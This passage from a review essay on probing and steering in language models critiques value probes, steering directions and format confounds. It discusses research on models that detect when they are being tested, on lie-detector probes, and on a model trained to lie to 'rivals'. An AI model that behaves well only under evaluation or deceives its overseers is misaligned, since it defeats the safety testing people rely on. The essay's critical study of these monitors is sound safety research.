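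The scores at the end of the prompt are more interesting because those activations come before the answer and could influence it. But the 0.725 score for choices may reflect features of the dilemma. If a model usually picks the less risky option, a probe that detects which option is less risky will predict the choice, whether or not the model uses the activations the probe reads to decide. The chance-level result for choices involving the model's own answer is also hard to interpret, because the information may have been absent or may have been lost in the compression to 256 numbers.

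The results were clearer when Chetvergov and colleagues tested the probes on other collections of dilemmas and compared each probe's score with a baseline from scrambled labels. The median score was 0.773 above the baseline for ratings, 0.263 above for free answers, and 0.121 below for choices. A probe could predict choices fairly well within one collection, but what it had learned did not help it predict choices in others. An auditor would need probes that transfer in this way to forecast a model's decisions in new situations.

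Behaviour was more consistent than this might suggest. Among the 17 configurations with usable data, 10 passed all the researchers' tests for a link between ratings and choices, and all 17 showed a link in the expected direction in every collection. At the median, a model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. In one situation, however, GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its paired comparisons. When the model answered freely, it wrote about legal options and safety.

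Chetvergov and colleagues also had scoring models assign a profile of Schwartz's ten values to each kind of output. The median rank correlation of these profiles was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. Profiles from a separate 40-item questionnaire had almost no relation to those from free answers (0.04, in the 14 configurations that allowed the comparison).

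These correlations are exploratory because Chetvergov and colleagues had decided in advance to rely on a comparison of profiles only if at least 80% of the data in every collection was valid, and no configuration met that standard. The main scorer found no value in almost half of the free answers, so low correlations with free answers may come partly from the scoring. The order of the options is another source of error because it affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. This adds to the concern about BACH-V's fixed option A.

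### Why the best probe is not the best steering direction

So far, a probe's weights have been used both to read a concept and to change it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why one direction is unlikely to be best for both.

Suppose that activations from cautious and daring prompts have different means but spread out around those means in the same way. Write Δμ for the difference between the means. Write Σ for the within-class covariance, a table of how much the coordinates vary, separately and together, among prompts of the same class. A probe that scores activations by w·h separates the classes well when the gap between their average scores is large compared with the spread of scores inside each class:

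separation = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

To find the best w, set u = Σ^½w. The ratio becomes (u·Σ^−½Δμ)² / (u·u), which is largest when u points along Σ^−½Δμ. Converting back gives the Fisher discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

This generally points in a different direction from Δμ. A small example shows what the extra factor does. Let the activation have two coordinates,

h₁ = c + n + e and h₂ = n

where c is +1 for cautious prompts and −1 for daring ones, n is the formality of the text, and e is noise. Formality and noise are independent of caution and of each other, and each has a variance of 1. Then

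Δμ = (2, 0), Σ = [2 1; 1 1] and Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2, −2)

Formality also affects the first coordinate, so the best probe subtracts the second coordinate to cancel it, which doubles the separation from 2 to 4. But cautious prompts are no less formal than daring ones. Steering with (2, −2) therefore adds caution but also lowers formality, a combination that cautious prompts do not usually produce. Steering with (2, 0) changes only what differs between the classes.

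In neuroimaging, researchers call w a filter and the direction along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 how to get from one to the other: multiply the filter by Σₕ, the covariance of all the activations with both classes pooled. If a fraction π of the prompts are cautious, pooling adds the spread between the two means:

Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

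Multiplying by the Fisher discriminant then gives

Σₕw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ

The factor in brackets is a single number, so the pattern lies exactly along the mean difference. In the example with equally many prompts of each kind, the factor is 2 and the pattern is (4, 0).

Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range between the two directions, using

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ takes full account of the covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the example, λ = 1 yields a direction of (1, −0.5), between (1, −1) and (1, 0). In a real model, which has more coordinates than the researchers have examples, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, and some λ is necessary to compute a direction at all.

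Their experiments tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. For steering towards truth, they measured the increase in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

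A stronger push can make any direction look effective, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects. They adjusted each push until it changed the next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. But the mean difference was better for steering. On truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, and the best steering directions lay nearer to the mean difference than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In four of those 59, the ranges of near-best directions overlapped. The pattern is consistent, but the 60 combinations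 aren't independent tests, because they include neighbouring layers of the same three models.

The sentiment results show that the size of the gap depends on the setup. In the main experiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. However, the probe's inputs were long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same text, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

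BACH-V steered with probe weights, as *VISPA* does. Steering with these weights may have only a weak effect even when the model represents the concept and uses it. A null result from steering with a probe direction is therefore poor evidence against a causal role, and researchers should try the mean difference before drawing a conclusion. However, Haufe's formula does not show that the mean difference is a cause, because it recovers any pattern that correlates with the labels, including anything that merely accompanies the concept.

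### Readable directions with little control

Tool use provides an unusually clean comparison. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, had models begin every step of a solution with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code", where "Code" meant that the model would call a tool to run a program. They looked for directions that separated the two headings in Llama 3.1 70B, scaled them all to the same length, and used each to discourage tool use on 200 maths problems:

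| Direction | AUROC as a probe | Tool calls per problem after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |

The linear probe distinguished the headings perfectly, and the shuffled-label result indicates that this accuracy was not due to the classifier's flexibility. But steering with the probe's direction still left 1.235 tool calls per problem, only about a quarter fewer than steering with a random direction. Steering with the mean difference left 86% fewer than the random direction. Tool use in this model is therefore easy to control, but a researcher who chose the steering direction by probe accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

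The effect of the mean difference depends partly on the prompt format. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues took a vector from prompts with "Code" headings and applied it to prompts where those headings were "Action_B". It still removed 70% of tool calls, so it does more than suppress the word "Code". But a vector from JSON-formatted prompts removed only 15.5% of calls when applied to prompts with ordinary headings.

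With empathy, even the mean difference had a limited effect. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, studied two components of replies to people in distress: recognising what someone is going through, and responding with warmth. Jisun found a readable direction for each in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. To check that the directions did more than track surface wording, Jisun computed a score from a separate sentence encoder and subtracted the part of each projection that this score could predict. The classes remained well separated in every model. This text-encoder control is useful, but a single score may not capture all the information available from the encoder.

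Jisun then steered with the warmth direction and scored the replies with an automatic classifier on a scale from 0 to 2. The score rose by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. These gains are about 26%, 8% and 4% of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. In Llama, the gain appeared only at a layer where the direction was more entangled with surface wording. A panel of six people could not reliably tell warmer replies from cooler ones in a calibration test, so nobody knows whether readers would notice the change.

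Steering along the recognition direction didn't change recognition scores, but Jisun declines to call this a null result. The classifier could not reliably distinguish between the replies in 16 pairs that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. If it missed differences written in by hand, it would probably also miss those that steering produces. Removing the direction from every layer lowered the recognition score in Gemma, even after a correction for shorter replies, so the direction may have some causal role in that model that adding it did not reveal.

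The case closest to the card game concerns gambling after a win or a loss. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, like a fall in the price of shares they haven't sold, and less after one that is settled. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, each with an open and a settled version. On 756 new pairs, the settled version scored higher on this direction 91.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% on prompts that also asked for a bet or an investment decision.

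Walsh and Barkett then steered along the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and rated its appetite for risk from 1 to 5. At every steering strength, the median change in both answers was zero. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or "open", although steering along a direction that controlled risk-taking should have raised the wager one way and lowered it the other.

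Walsh and Barkett also tested whether prompts that lay further along the direction led to larger bets. Initially, an increase of one standard deviation went with an extra 84 francs. After they controlled for the subject of the prompt, the sums involved and similar features, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the size of the gap along the direction had almost no correlation with the change in the wager (0.07) or in the risk rating (0.00). The initial association came largely from the kinds of prompts in the sample, and probe results can be confounded in the same way.

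Walsh and Barkett conclude that the direction probably tracks the meaning of the prompt without affecting which number the model chooses. Their steering results support this only weakly, because a closely related vector had little effect even on the output it should have affected most. When they used it to steer the model as it labelled situations settled or open, the share labelled settled rose only from 14% to 20%. The push may have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that the missing reversal rules this out, but a push that was too weak would have no clear effect in either direction. Their strongest push had a length of 150, while Sadeghi and Becker measured activations with a length of about 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B, a larger model of the same family. Activations in the 4B model may be shorter, but a sweep over layers and much larger strengths would be needed before the null result could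 show that the model decides without this information.

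## Experiments that vary prompt wording and format

Walsh and Barkett found a link between a direction and betting, but it largely disappeared once they controlled for the kinds of prompts in their sample. Comparisons of stated values with decisions face the same problem on a larger scale, because a questionnaire and a task differ in many ways at once. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the questionnaire asked for ratings of short portraits of people, while each dilemma came from a Reddit post and offered four possible actions. The two formats also differed in length, layout, register and form of answer. Questionnaire scores varied more than decisions across five wordings of the instructions, by 9.3% of their mean compared with 2.5%.

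A direction derived from prompts in one format can pick up features of that format. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for caution on ratings of "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Cautious answers are high numbers, so the probe may learn to detect high numbers. If the researcher then applies it to a card game in which cautious players answer with a low number because they turn over few cards, the probe would score cautious play as daring. The researcher might then report a gap between the model's self-ratings and its play that comes entirely from the scales running in opposite directions.

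The most careful experiments on this problem are about whether a model detects that it is being tested. As in work on values, researchers contrast two sets of prompts and name the resulting direction after the difference they intended.

### A test detector that learned the layout of tests

A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would make safety evaluations misleading, so researchers have looked for this detection in activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from the mean difference between activations in testing and deployment (ordinary use). It compared them with random probes and with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. These baselines do not cover layout, although standard test questions often list lettered options and people rarely do so when they ask a chatbot for help.

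Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a 2×2 design to separate context (test or ordinary use) from format (benchmark or casual). The tests in benchmark format were questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics from three public collections. The tests in casual format were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. The ordinary-use prompts in casual format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions to produce the ordinary-use prompts in benchmark format.

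Devbunova then trained linear probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe saw only benchmark tests and casual ordinary prompts, as in earlier work. The paired probe saw all four kinds. These are the percentages that each probe classified as tests:

| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | Public test questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
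| Test | Casual | MuTual first turns | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | Rewritten ShareGPT | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the prompt format in every row. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two sets used to train the probe. Formal language does not explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the ShareGPT messages as tests when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but left them free-form. Some benchmark rewrites initially contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in by mistake. Removing these raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had made the effect look smaller. The results were similar in all the layers Devbunova reported, from the 8th to the 31st.

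The 94.5% figure needs interpretation because a user's question rewritten with four lettered options does look like a test. The prompt is labeled ordinary use because of its origin, which the model has no access to. A probe that classifies the prompt as a test might be correctly detecting that the model represents it as one, which would be reasonable given the format. Either way, the standard probe cannot distinguish a representation of being tested from a representation of multiple-choice layout.

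The paired probe may not solve the problem, because every ordinary prompt in its training data began as a ShareGPT message and every test prompt came from some other collection. The probe could do well in all four cells by recognising ShareGPT's topics and phrasing. Its perfect score on casual tests adds to this suspicion. The first turn of an everyday dialogue usually gives no sign that anyone is testing the model, so it is hard to see what the probe detected if not the source. Devbunova describes the casual test prompts as an approximation, and they were also shorter than the others. The held-out prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so they could not reveal whether the probe relied on the source.

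Source recognition is a realistic concern. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts drawn from 18 datasets. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time from the raw activations, and 96.6% of the time from features that another network had extracted from them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the malicious-prompt probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. The probe had learned something general, though less than the first figure suggested. Researchers could run the same check here by training the paired probe with MuTual as the casual test, then trying it on casual tests from a source not used in training.

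In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked a wide range of open-weight models to judge which of Devbunova's prompts were tests. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 for the best model on ordinary chat transcripts. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on the transcripts but 0.508, about chance, on Devbunova's prompts. It recognised benchmark-format tests but also mistook nearly all the reformatted ordinary prompts for tests. Models' explicit judgments therefore follow format too, at least when they see only a short prompt.

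### Thirty-six framings around the same task

Researchers can rule out differences between datasets by keeping the task text fixed and changing only the words around it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one suggested a test and the other suggested ordinary use. Researchers still have to choose the wording, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much that choice matters.

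Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair went around identical task text. Noël computed a difference-of-means vector for each pair and measured how well it separated 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or deployment, using a score common in this field:

score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| in any layer

Researchers have used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of tests. Noël found that the answer depended on the framing. The three pairs below share a test framing, in which an oversight team monitors the model's conduct, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size across four sizes of Qwen2.5.

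| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The first framing would lead a researcher to conclude that test awareness grows with model size, and the third that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 and negative in 15.

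Correlations based on four models are usually too noisy to interpret, so Noël tested the trends by splitting the 400 prompts in half and calculating each pair's trend with model size on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts in each half. So the trends come mostly from the framings, and other prompts from the same collection would probably reproduce them. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, a family from a different developer.

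The directions themselves varied in the same way. Noël built two directions from one framing pair, using different tasks for each, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure sounds like strong evidence of a stable representation, but it follows almost automatically from the design. If an activation is roughly a framing part f plus a task part t, then

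v = mean(f_test + t) − mean(f_ordinary + t) = f_test − f_ordinary

The task part cancels, so changing the tasks hardly changes v. The direction computed from a single task had a similarity of 0.99 to the one from the full set. High agreement between halves of a dataset therefore shows that the calculation is repeatable, but not whether the direction represents being tested or some other difference between the two framings.

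A similarity of 0.37 is still far above the near-zero value expected for random vectors in such a large space. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in direction to a component common to all the framings, 40% to the particular test framing and 32% to the particular ordinary framing. These shares imply a similarity of about 0.27 between directions from two pairs with no framing in common; the average of 0.37 is higher because some pairs share a framing. Averaging all 36 directions would divide each of the two framing-specific parts by six, so the common component would account for about 70% of the remaining variance. This average would be a better candidate for a test-awareness direction than the direction from any single pair, although all the test framings might share some other feature, such as a formal description of supervisors or scoring.

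### Why more test questions do not fix the score

Noël also split the variation in scores into variance components, a method from educational testing. An examiner who marks essays may want to know how much of the spread in marks comes from the students, how much from the essay topics, and how much from particular students suiting particular topics. Here the models take the place of the students, and framings and test prompts are the conditions of measurement:

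score = overall mean + model + framing + prompts + (model × framing) + (model × prompts) + remainder

Each term's share of the total variance indicates how much that term contributes to differences between scores. In Qwen2.5, the model term accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

The model × framing term undermines comparisons between models more than any other term. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.18 under one framing, but A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.22 under another. Thousands of extra test prompts would make these four scores more precise, but which model appears more aware of tests would still depend on the framing. Finding out which model tends to score higher requires testing more framings.

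Noël's formula expresses this as a reliability between 0 and 1. Let M be the variance between models, F the model × framing variance, I the model × prompts variance and R the remainder. With k framings and n sets of prompts,

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Adding prompts increases n but does not reduce F. For the usual design, with one framing and one set of prompts, Noël estimated a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that F is about 47 times as large as M. Unlimited framings with the original number of prompts would raise it to 0.54, still below the conventional target of 0.80, because the model × prompts variance remains. Noël estimates that nine framings would reach the target if models really differ as much as published scores suggest.

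The exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for other models. The 0.8% comes from four closely related models, which may not differ much in test awareness. The corresponding figure was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. But in all three families, the model × framing variance exceeded both the variance between models and the model × prompts variance.

Noël accepts that the size of the framing component depends on the framings chosen, so one could object that Noël picked unusually diverse ones and then measured that diversity. Noël replies that two published results, by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues in 2025 and Archit Manek in 2026, disagree about whether the score rises or falls with size, and that both correlations lie within the range the 36 pairs produced. This is a weak defence, because that range, from −0.99 to +0.94, includes almost every possible correlation, and because the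 two studies used different models. The framings themselves are a better answer. Noël prints the wording behind the table above, and another researcher could easily have written a description of an agent at work or of a private chat. A narrower set would probably shrink the framing component, but a study with only one framing cannot estimate it.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar pattern in probes for deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the tokens used, the facts the model stated, and the instructions telling it to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

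They interpret this variation more favourably than Noël does. They think deception comes in several kinds, and that different instructions produce probes for different kinds. On a test of lying under pressure, a probe from the default instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, while one from instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Because they picked the best probe for each test after seeing the results, some of this gain may be luck. But the idea is plausible, and it could apply to values. Caution about money and caution about physical danger might have different directions because they are partly different things, and averaging over framings would then blur a real distinction. A researcher could check whether such a difference is just an accident of wording by writing several framings for each kind of caution and seeing whether directions agree more within a kind than between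 kinds.

In a last check, Noël found that a classifier that only counted words could separate the two classes of the 400 scoring prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" marked the test prompts, while "write" and "message" marked the ordinary ones. Noël also took Manek's prompt pairs and randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which should remove any consistent meaning. The resulting directions still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. This weakens one of Nayan and colleagues' arguments for a representation independent of format, which is that their probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they rewrote held-out prompts from the same collection. The two classes in that collection differ so much in vocabulary and layout that paraphrasing may have left many differences a probe could recognise.

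### When two labels always agree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined what happens when two properties coincide in every training example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. In the experiments, the system prompt says whether a flag is set to 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt uses new letters for the two values, so a probe cannot succeed just by reading which letter the model is about to write.

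Let t be the true value and a the answer the game prescribes, each coded as +1 or −1. For allies a = t, and for rivals a = −t. Suppose a probe's score is a mixture of the two:

score = αt + βa

For allies this equals (α + β)t, and for rivals (α − β)t. If the training data contain only allies, any probe with α + β above zero classifies them perfectly. A probe with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 also classifies rival cases correctly, but one with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 gets every rival case wrong. The training data don't justify calling either one a truth probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

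Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probes' low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

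Mixed data help because fitting them requires both α + β and α − β to be positive, which rules out a probe that mainly follows the prescribed answer. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Sample size seems unlikely to explain the benefit, since more ally trials would still not distinguish the two labels.

The coincidence makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. Ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on versions of Llama and Mistral, respectively, that gave rivals the same answer whatever the truth. The game also states the flag's value in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy. Simple copying is less likely in a variant where the model had to work out the value from a comparison, because a mixed probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. These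 results don't show that Gemma used the information, and steering the reward-trained model along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions for dealing with rivals and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each version. With one version, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a fixed probe from a reference version scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the new probe's failure. If researchers retrain a caution probe for every questionnaire, a change in its score may therefore come from the probe even when the model represents caution in the same way. Reporting a fixed probe's scores next to those of the retrained probes would help show whether the probe or the model's representation has changed.

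### Crossing the formats of questionnaires and decisions

The caution probe at the start of this section has the same structure as Jayabahu's game. Caution always goes with a high number in the questionnaire but with a low one in the card game. A probe trained only on questionnaire items could have learned either caution or high numbers. Adding reversed items such as "I enjoy taking chances" would separate the two. So would asking how many cards the model wants to leave face down, since a cautious player would give a high number.

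Answer format affects measured values even without probes. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to models from several families. They read the answers in three ways: from the probability of the option's label, from the probability of the full answer, and from the text the model wrote. They also tried three prompt styles, reversed the order of the option labels, and replaced letters with numbers. A model with stable values should give the same answers throughout, but the answers shifted widely under all three methods. The probability of the full answer was the most stable measure overall, and larger models were more consistent. For some models, switching between the token "A" with and without a leading space changed more than half of the answers.

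Shen and colleagues then had the models rate actions that expressed opposing values. In most cases, the correlation between these ratings and the survey answers was only 0.1 to 0.3. Unstable measurement could account for part of this weakness. As a rule of thumb,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Shen and colleagues averaged over prompt styles and option formats before calculating the correlations. This should have reduced the problem, so instability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

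Some results on values are more reassuring. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) studied ten values and varied the role given to the model, the definitions of the values and the response scale. On average, 85 to 92% of responses matched the most common response for the same scenario and value. Changing the prompt mostly affected how strongly a model expressed a value, and seldom whether the model encouraged or discouraged that value. Agreement may be easier here than in a choice between two attractive options, since many of the ten values will have little to do with a given scenario.

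The shift can be larger when the type of question changes. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that direct questions and forced choices placed the same models at different points on a map of cultural values. Some of the difference came from how the models answered the direct questions. 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10, and Llama refused up to 30% of the questions. A forced choice doesn't allow a middling answer. Similarly, the correlations Mahajan and colleagues measured depended on whether the abstract comparisons, the dilemmas or both allowed neutral answers.

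Answer format also matters for steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested whether steering that worked on multiple-choice questions also worked in free text. It did for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, however, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A vector that controls which option a model chooses may therefore not control the same trait in its writing. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) guards against this problem by testing its value vectors on questionnaires, ratings of responses to real user queries, and situational dilemmas.

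For caution, a comparison between questionnaires and decisions would have to cross at least these features:

| Feature | Usual questionnaire | Usual decision task | How to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | Rating | Number, option or free text | Use every form on both sides |
| Meaning of a high number | More cautious | Less cautious | Reverse some items and some games |
| Options | Fixed order, neutral midpoint | Forced choice | Shuffle order and labels; run each side with and without neutral answers |
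| Vocabulary | Names the trait | Describes stakes and payoffs | Describe caution without naming it; name it in some tasks |
| Length and layout | One short sentence | Several lines of rules | Put items in longer passages; shorten the rules |
| Source | Published inventory | Researchers' own prompts | Draw both from several sources |

The vocabulary row matters especially for risk-taking, where a vector may respond to words about gambling. Six features with two settings each make 64 combinations for each side of the comparison. Researchers don't need to run them all in full. They can randomly assign settings to each prompt, so that no feature consistently goes with caution, and keep some combinations out of training. A caution direction learned from questionnaires would be much more convincing if it predicted decisions in formats that weren't used to train it.

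Crossing prompt features can control only for the features that someone has thought to vary. It also can't remove every difference between the questionnaire and the game, because the comparison depends on some difference between describing oneself and choosing. If a researcher kept making the questionnaire more like the game, the item would eventually read "How many cards would you turn over?", followed by the rules. The formats would then match, but the model would be predicting one decision, and its answer would provide little evidence about how it describes its values in general. The wording can also change which persona answers, and a questionnaire about oneself prompts that change more directly than a card game does.

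## Experiments that vary the conversation and the persona

A model can drift from one persona into another over a conversation, even if no single prompt requests the change. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* proposes using persona vectors to detect this drift. This works only if a vector represents the same trait at the fiftieth message as at the first. Devbunova showed that reformatting a single prompt can mislead a probe, and a conversation of that length changes far more of the input than its format.

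### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions on basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. They presented each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then trained a logistic regression to separate true answers from false ones. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represents an answer it would not have given.

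Lampinen and colleagues first fitted a direction for truth on questions with no conversation before them. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers, false answers to new questions scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. They suspected that the first direction tracked which answer was the right one to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions, where the right answer to give is the false one, to the training data.

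To follow the improved direction over a conversation, they computed a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

Here φ is the regression's score for an answer. A question adds 5 to the margin if the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, and subtracts 5 if the scores are swapped. A negative margin means the direction mostly ranks false answers above true ones.

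Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for basic science stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's own topic became negative in both cases. Gemma's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

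| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Neither conversation had much effect on the results for general facts, but the results for questions such as "Are you a large language model?" got worse after the model had played a god. The researchers also used the more outlandish chakras conversation because the correct answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute.

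The role the model plays seems to matter more than the topic. The result was similar when Gemma generated its own replies in the consciousness conversation. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides. But a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings for questions about the story's subject. After the chakras conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly restored the margin. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

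Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the model's current role, and that the model's underlying knowledge need not have changed. This leaves two possible descriptions of the direction: its meaning changes during the conversation, or it always meant something like "true according to the character now speaking" and "factuality" was the wrong name for it. The opposite-day questions can't show which description is right, because a character playing that game still knows the real answers. They separate what a character says from what it believes, but not what it believes from what the model would say by default.

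The researchers also tried steering. Steering at the answer token would come too late, so they fitted a new direction at the token before it to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no conversation, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely, as intended. It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely on questions about chakras. A steering vector that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. The experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction itself has a causal role, because the two directions come from different token positions.

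Context can override even concepts with a fixed everyday meaning. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, told Gemma 4 31B that the days of the week come in a new, scrambled order. Just before the model answered, the distances between its activations for the seven days matched the new order well (a rank correlation of 0.87) and the usual order not at all (−0.03). Replacing one day's activation with a second day's made the model answer with the day that follows the second day in the new order. Some smaller models kept the usual order.

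### Persona as a confound

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which played either the default assistant or one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. Most of the published truth and lie probes they tested did well in Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so the probes could have separated them by detecting the persona.

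The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. The score of one probe, which reads the activation when the model replies to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of another, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The scores of two other probes hardly changed.

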